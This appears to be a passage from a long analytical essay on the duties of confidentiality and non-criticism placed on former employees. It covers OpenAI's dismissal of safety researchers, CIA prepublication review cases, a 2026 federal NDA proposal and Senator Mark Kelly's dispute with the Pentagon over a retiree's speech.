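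OpenAI needed some duty of confidentiality here. The researchers themselves thought the leak was harmful because it undermined their attempt to get rival labs to agree not to build models whose reasoning nobody can read. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also feared a race towards such designs. A lab that could not dismiss people for leaking would have much less reason to let outside investigators read its records.

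But the same duty gives an employer a convenient way to remove a critic. OpenAI wrote the rules, ran the investigation, judged the result and has published no evidence. The researchers said its policies for the Hugging Face investigation were still developing while Korbak worked on it. Safety staff who deal with outside experts regularly discuss sensitive matters, so a determined employer can often find a message that went too far. However, an employer that acted fairly may be unable to prove it, since publishing evidence of a leak could reveal the secret again. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi accepts that OpenAI may have legal, ethical and practical reasons for not explaining itself, but thinks its record justifies suspicion.

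OpenAI had tolerated blunt criticism from the three until then. In September, Balesni posted that he thought AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill all humans, and Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad that he was allowed to say so. This tolerance is some evidence for the company's account, though dismissing them over those posts would have been much harder to defend than doing so over a leak.

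Aschenbrenner's story counts the other way. In 2024, OpenAI accused him of leaking a document he had shared with outside researchers. He said he had removed the confidential parts, and that OpenAI told him he would have received only a warning if he had not written the security memo he sent to the board. As far as thezvi had seen, OpenAI had not denied this, but it is only Aschenbrenner's side of the dispute.

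An OpenAI employee facing an accusation like this could once have lost vested equity as well as a job. Jacob Hilton, who used to work there, wrote that under the agreements staff signed on joining, they could lose that equity if they were dismissed for "cause", which included a breach of confidentiality. OpenAI had dropped that term by June 2024.

Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups. He, Wang and Balesni asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with such groups. Clear rules would place little burden on the company and would protect its secrets better than vague ones. Giving written reasons for a dismissal, and having someone outside management review them, would make abuse even harder.

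### Where the arguments stop

All three researchers criticised OpenAI publicly within days of leaving. In 2024 the company had dropped its standard ban on criticism by former employees, but it could still hold them to confidentiality. It did not need both promises to protect its research.

Barnes points out that criticism based on what a person saw inside a lab would usually breach the confidentiality term anyway, so the non-disparagement term matters only when she relies on public information. The investment and danger arguments cannot justify silencing that criticism, because it reveals nothing confidential.

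Even some confidentiality terms go further than those arguments support. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who signed the 2024 letter, accepts that companies have a legitimate interest in protecting confidential information. He distinguishes trade secrets, which could help a competitor copy a system, from everything else a company keeps private. If managers said in a meeting that they did not care whether their AI made fair decisions, a typical confidentiality term would cover the remark, although a rival could learn nothing about the technology from it.

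The trust argument gives a little support to bans on criticism. Achiam worried that product teams would shun a colleague who might later criticize their launch, which the colleague could do without revealing a secret. But lab staff already know that a colleague may one day join a competitor, which threatens them more than a critical interview would, and they still have to work together.

Non-disparagement terms are easiest to justify in a legal settlement, because two sides who have fought over a known grievance may both want to stop discussing it. Most researchers who leave a lab have no lawsuit to settle, and a lifetime ban also covers anything the company does after they leave. The argument for settlements applies much better to a promise that binds both sides and covers only the dispute they are settling.

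Consent depends on when the term appears. A candidate who reads it before accepting a job can compare offers and go elsewhere. An employee who first sees it when she resigns may lose what she has already earned if she refuses. Aschenbrenner turned down equity that had not yet vested, while Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing equity that had already vested. The moral difference is clear whatever test a judge would use to decide whether a person agreed freely.

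A defender can reply that AI researchers are well paid and can hire lawyers, and that Kokotajlo refused to sign. The reply has some force for people who understood what they were signing. But Barnes did not take the clause literally, because she assumed OpenAI could not mean to sue her over true and reasonable remarks. OpenAI also forbade signers to mention the agreement, so recruits could not learn from them what they would face on leaving. A lab that wants to rely on consent could show candidates its exit terms before they accept the job.

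## The view that a position of trust creates duties that outlast the job

Another argument for secrecy terms depends less on the bargain between employer and employee than on the trust placed in the employee. Some jobs give people access to secrets that could get others killed, and on this view anyone who accepts that access must protect the secrets after leaving, whatever the pay was. The idea comes from the law of fiduciaries, people such as trustees and company directors who are trusted to act for someone else and must put that person's interests first. Employees owe their employers a milder loyalty of the same kind, and courts have had to decide how much of it continues after they leave.

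American judges have developed this view mainly in cases about the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). Former CIA officers must submit their writing to the government for clearance before publishing it, a duty called prepublication review. Courts upheld that duty in four decisions between 1972 and 2021. The agreements in those cases were confidentiality terms, and the judges did not read any of them as a promise not to criticise the government.

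### Victor Marchetti's article

Victor Marchetti joined the CIA in 1955 and became executive assistant to its deputy director. On joining, he promised never to divulge classified information without the director's written permission. When he resigned in 1969, he swore a wider oath covering any information about national defence and security, including the agency's staff and finances. He then wrote a novel about a fictional spy agency and a magazine article criticising the CIA. In March 1972 he sent *Esquire* and six other publishers an article about his experiences. *The Marchetti Case, New Case Law*, a document in the CIA's online reading room, records that the agency obtained the draft and a book outline, and that the material named agents.

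The government sued. A trial judge ordered Marchetti to submit anything he wrote about the CIA or intelligence, fiction included, 30 days before releasing it to anyone, and to publish none of it without permission. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia, Maryland and neighbouring states, kept the duty to submit but narrowed the ban. The CIA could block only classified information that was not already public, and it had to answer within 30 days. Marchetti could challenge a refusal in court, and he remained free to write about the CIA and "to criticize it as any other citizen may".

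The judges held him to his promise for two reasons. He could have refused to sign, in which case the CIA would not have hired him or shown him its secrets. They also thought the law would probably have implied a promise of secrecy even if he had signed nothing, because confidentiality was inherent in the job.

The court, however, would not enforce Marchetti's exit oath against unclassified information, because that would violate the First Amendment. It added in a footnote that the CIA had apparently given him nothing in return for the oath, which would generally make it unenforceable as a contract. OpenAI's exit paperwork had the same weakness, since the company offered departing employees only equity they had already earned.

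Under the ruling, a judge could check whether the CIA had classified a passage and whether it was already public, but not whether the CIA had a good reason to classify it. Judge Craven agreed with the rest of the ruling but objected that courts could protect reasonable secrets without protecting "the frivolous and the absurd."

Marchetti's book, which he wrote with John Marks, shows why that mattered. *Federal Court Supports CIA on 1974 Knopf Book*, a press report, says that the CIA first wanted 339 deletions, settled for 168 after negotiating with Marchetti and Marks, and later declassified 27 of those. The agency gave up half of its list before any judge ruled on it, so the first list was probably much longer than security required.

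### Frank Snepp's book profits

Frank Snepp signed a broader agreement than Marchetti's when he joined the CIA in 1968. He promised not to disclose classified information, and not to publish anything about the agency without its prior approval. The agreement's opening sentence described his job as a position of trust. He reaffirmed his duty of secrecy when he left in 1976. He then published *Decent Interval*, a book about the CIA in South Vietnam, without submitting it for approval, though he had led officials to believe he would. His publisher had already paid him about $60,000 in advances.

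In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that Snepp had breached his trust by skipping the review and so denying the CIA the chance to check his book. The government had conceded, for the purposes of the lawsuit, that the book contained no classified information. A former officer who relies on his own judgment may reveal a detail that looks harmless to him but that the agency, which knows more, would recognise as a clue to a source.

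The majority imposed a constructive trust, under which a court treats money in one person's hands as belonging to someone else. The remedy takes only what the author gained, so Snepp had to hand over everything he earned from the book. A separate order required him to submit his future writing. The justices reasoned that nobody could measure the damage such a book does, so ordinary compensation would deter no one. To win punitive damages, the government would have to go before a jury and might have to reveal the secrets it was trying to protect.

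Admiral Stansfield Turner, then director of the CIA, gave the main evidence of harm. He testified that sources had stopped working with the agency because of Snepp's book "and others like it", and that foreign intelligence services had complained. The majority noted that nobody contradicted him, but the trial judge had not allowed Snepp's lawyers to ask whether any particular source had left because of *Decent Interval*, or which other books Turner meant.

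Justice Stevens dissented, joined by Justices Brennan and Marshall. He wrote that if the book held no classified information, the CIA would have had to clear it unchanged. Snepp's profits therefore came from his own legitimate work, and taking them would unjustly enrich the government. Neither of Snepp's agreements mentioned this remedy, and Congress had not authorised it. Stevens also compared the duty to submit with a non-compete clause, a promise not to work for an employer's rivals. Courts enforce those clauses only as far as the employer reasonably needs, and usually strike down clauses with no limit of time or place. The majority replied that rules meant to preserve competition had no bearing on a contract that the CIA's director made to carry out a statutory duty to protect intelligence sources.

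Stevens's deepest objection was that the Court had created a drastic remedy to enforce a prior restraint, a restriction imposed before a person speaks. He worried that reviewers might delay a critical book or persuade its author to soften it more than secrecy required. The Court had also ruled without full briefing or argument, although the government had told it that punitive damages would be sufficient.

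The majority has the better case on the duty to submit, since a review is of little use if authors can skip it whenever they think their work is harmless. But Stevens has the better case on the royalties. Given what the government conceded, Snepp would have published the same book and kept the royalties if he had submitted it for review. Taking them punished him for evading the review, and the lower court had pointed out that punitive damages exist for that purpose.

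The majority added that the CIA could have imposed reasonable restrictions on Snepp without any agreement, and that his duties alone might have created a relationship of trust. Because he had signed an agreement, they did not have to decide how far such an unwritten duty would reach. They also relied on national security and a statute at each step, so whether a private employer can use their reasoning is a separate question.

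### George Blake's autobiography

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, dealt with a similar book in *Attorney-General v Blake* (2000). According to the opening of the judgment, George Blake worked for the British intelligence services from 1944 to 1961 and spied for the Soviet Union from 1951. He went to prison, escaped to Moscow and eventually wrote an autobiography, which Jonathan Cape published in Britain. Blake had promised not to disclose official information without consent, but the book's contents were no longer secret when it came out.

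The government first argued, much as the American government had in Snepp's case, that Blake owed it a fiduciary duty not to profit from his old position. The lower courts rejected this argument. The Court of Appeal reasoned that a duty of loyalty ends with the job. A former officer must still protect information that remains confidential, but Blake's information was no longer confidential.

In the House of Lords, the government argued for the first time that Blake should hand over his profits because he had broken a contract. Four of the five judges agreed. English courts normally measure compensation for breach of contract by what the claimant lost, and the government could not show any loss. Law Gazette's *Chancery law* called the ruling a significant change to contract law because it allowed a court to take the defendant's gains when ordinary damages would be inadequate. Lord Nicholls,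 who gave the leading speech, regarded the award as exceptional. All five judges rejected the government's separate attempt to block the payments under public law, which would have amounted to confiscating Blake's property without legal power.

The two countries' courts thus took the profits on different grounds, though Lord Nicholls thought Blake's promise closely resembled a fiduciary's duty. The two men's promises differed more than the grounds did. Snepp could have published his book lawfully after a review limited to finding secrets, whereas Blake's promise let the government withhold consent even for information that was no longer secret, and the judges still enforced it.

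### Classified information and embarrassing opinion

Unlike Snepp, the former CIA officer Ralph McGehee submitted his work to the agency before publishing it, under a secrecy agreement he had signed in 1952. The article he submitted in March 1981 accused the CIA of a campaign of deceit. He wrote that the agency had presented a revolt by the poor in El Salvador as a plot by the Soviet Union and its allies, and he cited earlier examples from Iran, Vietnam, Chile and Indonesia. The CIA replied within four days that parts of the article were secret. *The Nation* published the rest, and McGehee sued.

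McGehee lost his case, *McGehee v. Casey* (1983), in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The American government classifies information as "secret" if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause serious damage to national security. The CIA said that McGehee had identified countries where it had bases and had described an operation in Indonesia in enough detail to expose the agency's methods and sources. The judges read the agency's sworn explanations in private and accepted them, so the deletions stood. McGehee was not punished, because he had obeyed the rules.

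The ruling still gives former officials more protection than they had won in 1972. A restriction on their speech must protect a substantial government interest unrelated to suppressing speech and go no further than that interest requires. Judges must decide for themselves whether the CIA had good reason to classify each passage. They defer to the agency's expertise only if it gives specific reasons that connect the deleted words to the harm. This review largely filled the gap that had troubled Judge Craven.

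The judges also set a limit. "The government has no legitimate interest in censoring unclassified materials", they wrote. The First Amendment bars such censorship under a contract as well as under a general rule, even if the employee signed the contract, because the government may not impose an unconstitutional condition, a rule that makes a government benefit depend on giving up a constitutional right.

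Suppose a retired CIA officer writes, using only declassified records, that the agency ran a pointless operation and that its managers were cowards. She probably has to submit the manuscript for review, since it discusses the agency. The reviewers may check it for secrets, but they may not remove the insult. Under a non-disparagement term like OpenAI's, the insult itself would be a breach, and she would have no reviewer to clear it and no right to publish the rest. Snepp's case is consistent with this, because the Supreme Court took his profits from the book for skipping the review, and the government did not dispute his right to publish unclassified information.

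Judge Wald, who wrote the court's opinion, added a separate statement pointing out that under this limit, once reviewers find a passage properly classified, neither they nor the judges weigh the public's interest in knowing it. She did not think judges had the authority to weigh that interest, but she wanted some part of government to do so. Otherwise, in her view, the rules could permanently hide facts about past abuses that citizens need to judge the intelligence agencies.

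### Criticisms of prepublication review

By 2019 the system covered many more people than senior spies. According to the ACLU's case page, *Edgar v. Haines*, it restricts millions of current and former employees, whether or not they ever had access to sensitive information. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Edgar v. Haines* calls it a "far-reaching system of censorship". In the next challenge, the two groups represented five former officials who sued the CIA, the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

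The officials challenged the system as a whole. Some of the forms they had signed over the years bound them for life to submit any writing that touched on intelligence, including fiction. They lost in *Edgar v. Haines* (2021), decided by the Fourth Circuit, the same appeals court that had decided Marchetti's case. The court compared prepublication review to a funnel, in which agencies take in a broad range of writing and remove only a narrow range.

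The judges did not accept the officials' complaint that the review requirement was too broad. Agencies are looking for accidental disclosures, so they must see material that might contain a secret. The judges also thought the requirement could reasonably cover staff without security clearances, because they can overhear secrets.

The officials also said that reviewers removed facts already in the public domain, sometimes to spare an agency embarrassment. Melvin Goodman, who worked at the CIA for 24 years, believed the agency made every change to his book *Whistleblower at the CIA* for that reason. The court replied that former officials speak with authority. A former insider who repeats a reporter's claim may confirm a secret that readers might otherwise have doubted. This is a fair reason for caution about operations that remain classified, but it does not justify removing material to avoid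 embarrassment. The court did not decide whether reviewers had done so, because the officials had not challenged any particular deletion.

Richard Immerman's experience best supports the charge that reviewers remove too much. He had worked for the Director of National Intelligence and submitted a history of the CIA in 2013. He appealed against the deletions within the agency, and his published book contained roughly 80 per cent of the material that reviewers had first cut. Timothy Edgar, after whom the case is named, also thought some of his deletions unjustified, but he accepted them because he did not want to delay his book or upset the reviewers. These accounts come from the officials' own complaint, and no court had tested them. If Immerman's is accurate, what the public can read depends partly on how patient the author is.

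The remaining complaint is delay. The CIA aims to finish most reviews in 30 days and the National Security Agency in 25, but neither has a binding deadline. Goodman waited 11 months for one book. Even Admiral Turner, whose testimony had helped defeat Snepp, waited 18 months for clearance of his own book, and censors insisted on almost 100 deletions, according to *Muzzling the Media*, a press article. The court accepted that a long delay could leave writing of interest "only … to historians", but held that a few slow reviews did not make the system unconstitutional. It left authors free to sue over a specific delay.

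The judges agreed that the system makes people censor themselves. Some of the five had given up writing on certain subjects, which entitled them to sue. But the court found the system a reasonable way to protect national security, and said the officials had signed voluntarily and so waived their right to challenge the duty to submit. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Edgar v. Haines* (2020) records that nine media organisations joined it in asking the Supreme Court to take the case. The justices declined in May 2022.

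The ruling also made the limit set by the earlier judges less clear. The Pentagon's rules allow reviewers to remove "controlled unclassified information", a label for sensitive material that the government has chosen not to classify, as well as unclassified details that together might reveal a secret. The court approved rules that protect information that is "classified or otherwise sensitive", but it did not explain how this fits with the 1983 statement that the government has no legitimate interest in censoring unclassified material. Opinions still fall outside both categories, but former officials may now have to leave out more information.

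### Nondisclosure agreements for federal employees in 2026

The Trump administration wants to use secrecy agreements well beyond the security agencies. In May 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources department, published a draft agreement that any federal agency could require new and current staff to sign. Most of the government's roughly two million employees have never signed a secrecy agreement, according to NPR's *To stop leaks, the Trump administration wants federal workers to sign NDAs* (2026).

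The draft NDA for federal workers would treat former staff much as the CIA treats its former officers. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Trump administration proposes NDAs for federal workers to crack down on leaks*, they would need written permission to speak to journalists about information the government considers confidential, and the government could claim their royalties if they broke the agreement. The Supreme Court imposed that remedy on Snepp, a former CIA officer, because his job involved an "extremely high degree of trust". Under the draft, the same remedy could apply to a purchasing clerk who had never seen a classified document.

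OPM says that the agreement creates no new restrictions and only records existing duties, such as those in federal ethics rules and the Privacy Act. Scott Kupor, its director, argues that private companies routinely ask the same of staff who handle sensitive information. OPM's *Confidential Government Information Nondisclosure Agreement* (2026) cites leaks of plans for immigration raids and of the personal details of some 4,500 employees of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, nearly 2,000 of whom worked in frontline enforcement. The leak of personal details is a good example, since home addresses are not classified but publishing them can endanger people. A weaker example is OPM's claim that leaks about the January 2026 raid on Venezuela led newspapers to hold back stories to protect troops. The New York Times denied that it had a verified story or had withheld one, according to Military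 Times' *White House proposes all federal employees sign nondisclosure agreements* (2026).

Whether the draft adds nothing depends on its definition of confidential information, which begins with all "non-public, confidential, or proprietary information" and lists internal operations, personnel matters, purchasing and "pre-decisional or deliberative material". It ends with the condition that the material "should not be disclosed under applicable law". If that condition governs the whole list, OPM is right. If it governs only the last item, the agreement covers almost anything an employee learns at work, including many facts that no law makes secret, and a former employee who broke it could invoke the rulings for Marchetti and McGehee. A cautious person would not want to test which reading is correct. CBS News' *Trump administration proposes NDAs for all federal employees to curb leaks* quotes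 Jessica Levinson, a law professor, who says an agreement that records existing limits would do little, but one that silenced staff speaking as private citizens on public matters would be a problem.

Employees might not have much choice about signing either. OPM asked the public what agencies should do about employees who refuse, and NPR reports that a separate 2025 draft rule suggested firing them or banning them from future federal employment. Marchetti knew about his secrecy agreement before he took the job, but a civil servant with 20 years' service would be signing to keep a job she already has.

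Under the Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012, a federal agency may not implement or enforce a nondisclosure agreement unless it contains a prescribed statement preserving employees' existing whistleblower protections, including their rights to report wrongdoing to Congress, an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog) or the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation. OPM's draft exempts protected disclosures, but Ray Limon, a former government lawyer and personnel official, told NPR that its broad language could still discourage lawful reports because people would be unsure what was allowed.

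Wagner (2026) reported in *Lawmakers, unions and civil society groups urge withdrawal of governmentwide NDA plan* that more than 30,000 comments arrived within a month. The non-profit Protect Democracy (2026) and other groups filed a comment disputing that the agreement merely acknowledges existing duties. Senator Charles Grassley (2026), a Republican who co-founded the Senate's whistleblower caucus, filed a formal comment calling whistleblowers the government's most powerful tool against waste and fraud.

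Democrats then proposed two bills. In September, Democrats from Virginia proposed letting federal whistleblowers sue if their agencies disciplined them for violating a nondisclosure agreement (Wagner, 2026, *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs*). In November, Representatives Raja Krishnamoorthi and Greg Landsman introduced a bill to stop the government spending money to finalise or implement the plan, which Wagner (2026), in *OPM's plan to make feds sign NDAs faces new challenge*, described as effectively blocking it.

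## The view that power over speech ends when command ends

Former intelligence officers have a lifelong duty of secrecy because the secrets they learned can remain dangerous to reveal, so Frank Snepp was required to submit his book about the CIA for review. Most limits on what serving officials may say exist instead to keep an office working or to make sure that soldiers obey orders. Some judges and free-speech lawyers therefore conclude that the government's power to impose those limits should end when a person leaves the office or the military.

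That conclusion is easy to accept for a clerk who resigns but harder for military retirees, who keep a legal tie to the armed forces after they stop serving. In 2026 a dispute between Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, brought the question before a federal appeals court.

### Limits on people who are still serving

An Illinois school board dismissed Marvin Pickering, a teacher, after he wrote to a local newspaper criticising how the board raised and spent money. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), the Supreme Court ruled for him. The justices accepted that a public employer needs some control over staff speech. They weighed an employee's interest in commenting on public matters as a citizen against the government's interest in running its services efficiently. Nobody had shown that the letter interfered with Pickering's teaching or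 with the schools, and he did not work closely with the people he criticised.

The result depends heavily on the working relationship. If a school superintendent's deputy published the same letter, the two might be unable to keep working together, and the board would have a better reason to dismiss her. If she published it after leaving, there would be no working relationship to damage.

Pickering's employer reacted to a letter he had already published, but in 1989 Congress acted in advance, banning federal employees from accepting payment for speeches and articles, even on subjects unrelated to their jobs. The plaintiffs included a postal worker who lectured on the Quaker religion and a government microbiologist who reviewed dance performances. In *United States v. National Treasury Employees Union* (1995), known as *NTEU*, the Supreme Court held that the government needs a stronger justification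 for deterring many people in advance than for disciplining one person over one statement. It must show that the speech would harm the actual operation of government enough to outweigh the interests of all those speakers and their audiences. The government could not show this, so the employees won. A government department that made its staff promise never to criticise it would probably have to pass the same test.

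Soldiers have less freedom to speak than civilian officials. Howard Levy, an Army doctor, publicly urged soldiers to disobey orders to deploy during the Vietnam War, and a court-martial sent him to prison. The Supreme Court upheld the punishment in *Parker v. Levy* (1974). According to Reason's *D.C. Circuit Seems Disinclined To Let Pete Hegseth Punish a Senator* (2026), the justices thought the "fundamental necessity for obedience" in the "specialized society" of the armed forces could justify restrictions that would be unconstitutional elsewhere.

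The National Institute of Military Justice (2026), a non-profit concerned with fairness in military courts, reads the decision narrowly. Nobody disputed that the First Amendment left Levy's own words unprotected. The institute says the justices decided only that he could not escape punishment by arguing that the rules he broke were vague or might also cover other people's lawful speech. They did not decide which statements a serving soldier may safely make.

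In *United States v. Wilcox* (2008), the highest military court offered a test for when service members can be punished for their speech. Judges first ask whether the speech falls into one of the few categories that the First Amendment does not protect, such as obscenity. If it doesn't, they ask whether it has a "direct and palpable connection" to the military mission, and whether the need for discipline justifies punishment despite the cost to free speech.

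Serving officers still take a serious risk when they criticise their leaders. Jason Watson, an Air Force major, called for the impeachment of President Trump and Vice President Vance on the Capitol steps in July 2026. His charges include contemptuous words towards the president and conduct unbecoming an officer. His lawyer said he spent nearly 100 days in solitary confinement before a military judge found his detention unjustified, according to UA.News' *US judge orders release of Air Force major*. A civilian could have made the same speech without breaking any law on contempt for the president.

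### Why military retirees are the hard case

Most people leave the armed forces by discharge, which ends their legal connection with the military. Retirees, who have usually served at least 20 years, keep their rank and draw retired pay. Under federal law (10 U.S.C. 802(a)(4)), they also remain subject to the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal and disciplinary law of the armed forces. The Pentagon can recall them to active duty. About two million people remain legally tied to the military in this way after their active work ends.

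Medical retirees' tie to the military can be weak in practice. The Tenth Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, explained that if the country mobilised, they would generally go to civilian defence jobs unless they had critical skills or volunteered for particular military jobs. A disabled soldier who doesn't want retired status can ask to leave the Army altogether.

In *Larrabee v. Del Toro* (2022), the D.C. Circuit held that Congress could constitutionally subject members of the Fleet Marine Corps Reserve to courts-martial, because their status includes a general duty to obey orders. These reservists have left active duty but still receive pay. Larrabee, one of them, had challenged his court-martial for sexually assaulting a civilian.

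A retired captain commands nobody and takes no daily orders. The armed forces therefore lack present command over him, meaning the authority an organisation has over serving members who must follow its orders. Until 2026, judges had not had to decide whether the limits on a soldier's speech depended on present command or on continuing military status.

### The video and the censure

Mark Kelly flew 39 combat missions in the First Gulf War and four space shuttle flights before he retired from the Navy in 2011. Arizona elected him to the Senate as a Democrat in 2020, and he sits on the committees that oversee the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. In 2025 he criticised President Trump's deployment of National Guard troops to American cities. He also called for an investigation into military strikes on boats that the administration said were smuggling drugs. In an attack on 2 September,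 a second strike reportedly killed survivors clinging to the wreckage.

On 18 November 2025, Kelly and five other Democratic members of Congress, all veterans of the armed forces or intelligence services, released a video addressed to "members of the military". Kelly introduced himself as a former Navy captain. The group accused the administration of turning the military against American citizens, and Kelly told viewers, "Our laws are clear. You can refuse illegal orders." The group did not name any order it thought was illegal. Law&Crime's *Astounded judges force DOJ lawyer to concede* recounts that Trump accused the six of "SEDITIOUS BEHAVIOR, punishable by DEATH!"

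Six days after the video came out, the Pentagon announced a review of Kelly's conduct and raised the possibility of recalling him to active duty for a court-martial. Kelly kept speaking publicly, and on 30 November he told CNN that a second strike to kill survivors seemed to be a war crime and that he would have refused the order.

Hegseth censured Kelly by letter on 5 January 2026. He accused Kelly of a "sustained pattern" of calling lawful operations illegal and advising troops to refuse related orders. The letter also covered Kelly's criticism of military leaders. Hegseth found him guilty of conduct "prejudicial to good order and discipline" and of "conduct unbecoming an officer", and warned that he might face criminal prosecution if he continued. Kelly could write a rebuttal but could not appeal.

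On the same day, the Navy began a proceeding to reconsider Kelly's retirement rank, which determines his pension. It gave him ten working days to respond and listed the censure letter as the only factual basis for the proceeding.

Kelly sued on 12 January. Federal prosecutors had meanwhile opened a criminal investigation into all six lawmakers. Law&Crime reports that it ended when a grand jury refused to indict them.

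### Judge Leon's injunction

On 12 February Judge Richard Leon, a George W. Bush appointee, blocked Hegseth from acting on the censure or reducing Kelly's rank and pay while the lawsuit continued. He gave his reasons in the *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia.

The government first argued that Leon should not hear the case yet, because Kelly had not gone through the Navy's procedures. Leon replied that those procedures would probably be futile. Hegseth had written the letter, nobody could appeal it, and by the government's own account Hegseth would have the final say on Kelly's rank and on any request to correct his record.

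Kelly claimed that Hegseth had retaliated against him for speaking. To win, he had to show that the First Amendment protected his statements, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking again, and that the statements had caused the response. Leon readily found that the response would deter speech. Hegseth was threatening Kelly's rank and pension, and 41 retired officers had told the court that many veterans were staying out of public debate for fear of reprisal. As for causation, Hegseth had stated in writing that he was censuring Kelly for his public statements.

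The case therefore depended mostly on whether the First Amendment protected what Kelly had said. Criticism of military policy normally has the highest protection, and the government did not argue that Kelly had incited anyone to imminent lawbreaking. It argued only that the reduced protection in *Parker* applied to retirees too. Leon found that every case the government relied on involved active-duty or reserve personnel, or speech on military bases. The one case about a retiree's words, from 1896, concerned a retired captain whom the Army had arrested for sending an offensive letter to a general. He challenged the manner of his arrest and the conditions of his confinement but raised no First Amendment claim.

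Leon reasoned that the distinction should matter because commanders need obedience from active-duty soldiers, and a serving officer who attacks a commander's credibility can weaken that obedience directly. Retirees also belong to civilian life, and he concluded that they cannot undermine discipline "as directly". He gave little weight to Congress's decision to keep retirees under military law, because the First Amendment limits the power of Congress.

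Showing that retirees do less harm to discipline than serving officers does not establish that their speech deserves full protection. If they can still do some harm, a judge could give them more freedom than serving officers but less than civilians. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026), filed by a free-speech group that is not a party to the case, offers an argument for full protection. The Supreme Court has refused to create new categories of unprotected speech by weighing the speech's value against its social cost. On this view, ordinary First Amendment rules apply unless the government can point to an established exception, and it has none for retirees.

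### Recall and influence

The Justice Department filed its appeal on 24 February. Hegseth had already responded to the ruling on social media with "Sedition is sedition, 'Captain'", according to OPB's *Pentagon appeals order blocking Sen. Mark Kelly’s punishment* (2026).

Assistant Attorney General Brett Shumate defended the censure in a brief that States Newsroom's *Limits on speech rights for military retirees at issue* (2026) quotes. He accepted that retired officers may have greater speech rights than serving ones "in some respects", but thought Leon was wrong to treat them exactly like civilians. According to The Spokesman-Review's *US appeals court weighs Pentagon bid to punish Senator Mark Kelly*, government lawyers argued that retired officers remain part of the armed forces, that the Pentagon can recall them, and that they can influence troops.

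The argument is more persuasive in a hypothetical case than in Kelly's. Suppose a general retires after commanding a division. Months later, the night before the division deploys, he records a message telling its soldiers not to board the planes. Many of them served under him and trust him more than they trust his successor. The message could do at least as much damage as Levy's remarks did, even though the general no longer commands anyone. Kelly's video is somewhat similar, since he spoke directly to serving troops and mentioned his Navy rank.

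FIRE's main reply is that a retired officer may persuade soldiers but cannot order them to do anything or punish them for ignoring him. If influence alone justified punishment, the best-informed speakers would have the least protection. The government's rule also fits badly with its concern about influence, because it would restrict an obscure retired captain but not a discharged sergeant with a million followers. At the appeal hearing, a government lawyer said that the limits would not apply to the 17 million discharged veterans who have no remaining tie to the military, according to Mountain Media News' *Whether Sen. Mark Kelly advised ‘disobedience’ to service members*.

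The power to recall retirees helps the government's case less than it first appears to. FIRE points out that many retirees will never be recalled, and that they live as civilians unless they are. If the Navy recalled Kelly, he would be back under command and *Parker* would apply to what he said from then on. The general in the example might also be punishable without any special rule for retirees, because urging soldiers to refuse an order within hours could amount to incitement, which the First Amendment does not protect.

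The government also relied on *Larrabee*, which allowed a military court to try a retiree for sexual assault. That ruling does not establish that the armed forces can reprimand a retiree for his opinions. Sexual assault is a crime for everyone, and the judges decided only whether a military court could try it, not how far the First Amendment protects a retiree's opinions. Serving soldiers are also subject to courts-martial, yet they keep some First Amendment rights.

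A 2020 precedent fits the government's argument better. The highest military court held that Senator John McCain, as a retired naval officer, could break the military rule against improperly influencing a court-martial. FIRE replies that this rule protects the fairness of a live trial and has nothing to do with criticism of policy. The distinction is fair, but the ruling shows that military law already treats a retired officer's words as potentially harmful in at least one setting.

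FIRE also cites Henry Dearborn and James Monroe, Revolutionary War veterans who attacked George Washington's military and foreign policies in the 1790s. Washington responded to Monroe's book by filling the margins of his copy with sarcastic comments. Neither man had a retired status like Kelly's, so Smedley Butler, a Marine Corps major general who retired in 1931, is a better example. He toured the country condemning American military interventions and published *War Is a Racket* in 1935. FIRE found no settled practice of punishing retirees for speeches like his.

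FIRE goes further than it needs to when it warns that the same reasoning could apply to retired police officers, civil servants and intelligence staff with government pensions. Congress has not placed those people under military law or given the government the same power to recall them. A court could accept the argument for military retirees and reject it for everyone else.

Other briefs for Kelly included one from the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, and one from the other five lawmakers in the video, according to Bloomberg Government's *Democrats Urge Court to Back Mark Kelly in Free Speech Fight* (2026). A group of former service secretaries, admirals and generals who had worked under presidents of both parties also supported him. The group grew from 41 members when Leon considered the case to 73 by the appeal, according to States United's *Kelly v. Hegseth*. In their brief,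 quoted in Reason's *Pete Hegseth Wants the D.C. Circuit To Let Him Punish a Senator* (2026), they wrote that no retired service member "could be lawfully sanctioned for these statements".

### Accurate advice and alleged intent

The government also narrowed the dispute by conceding to the appeals court that Kelly may "criticize military policy" and "question the legality of military operations". The National Institute of Military Justice thinks this should decide the case, since Kelly did little else. The government replies that he went beyond stating the law in the abstract. It says he meant to prompt troops to refuse particular lawful operations that he had called illegal.

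The institute replies with *Garrison v. Louisiana* (1964), in which the Supreme Court held that the government may not punish true statements about public affairs, even if the speaker had bad motives. The principle is strong but may not cover every case, since someone who truthfully tells a burglar that the back door is unlocked may still be helping to commit a crime. Kelly's words would be comparable only if he had been encouraging soldiers to disobey lawful orders, so the government needed good evidence that he was.

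When the appeals court heard the case on 7 May, the government's lawyer, John Bailey, confirmed to Judge Nina Pillard that Kelly had never told anyone to disobey lawful orders. Pillard noted that the Naval Academy teaches its students the duty to disobey unlawful ones. When she asked how the government knew what Kelly had intended, Bailey said that Hegseth had inferred it from a series of public statements. Bailey accepted that an instructor at a military academy could properly tell students the same thing Kelly had said, so the government's case rested on Hegseth's inference about Kelly's intent.

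Kelly's statement that he would have refused the second strike is the best evidence for that reading, because it concerned a specific operation. But he was answering an interviewer's question almost three months after the strike, when no soldier could still refuse the order.

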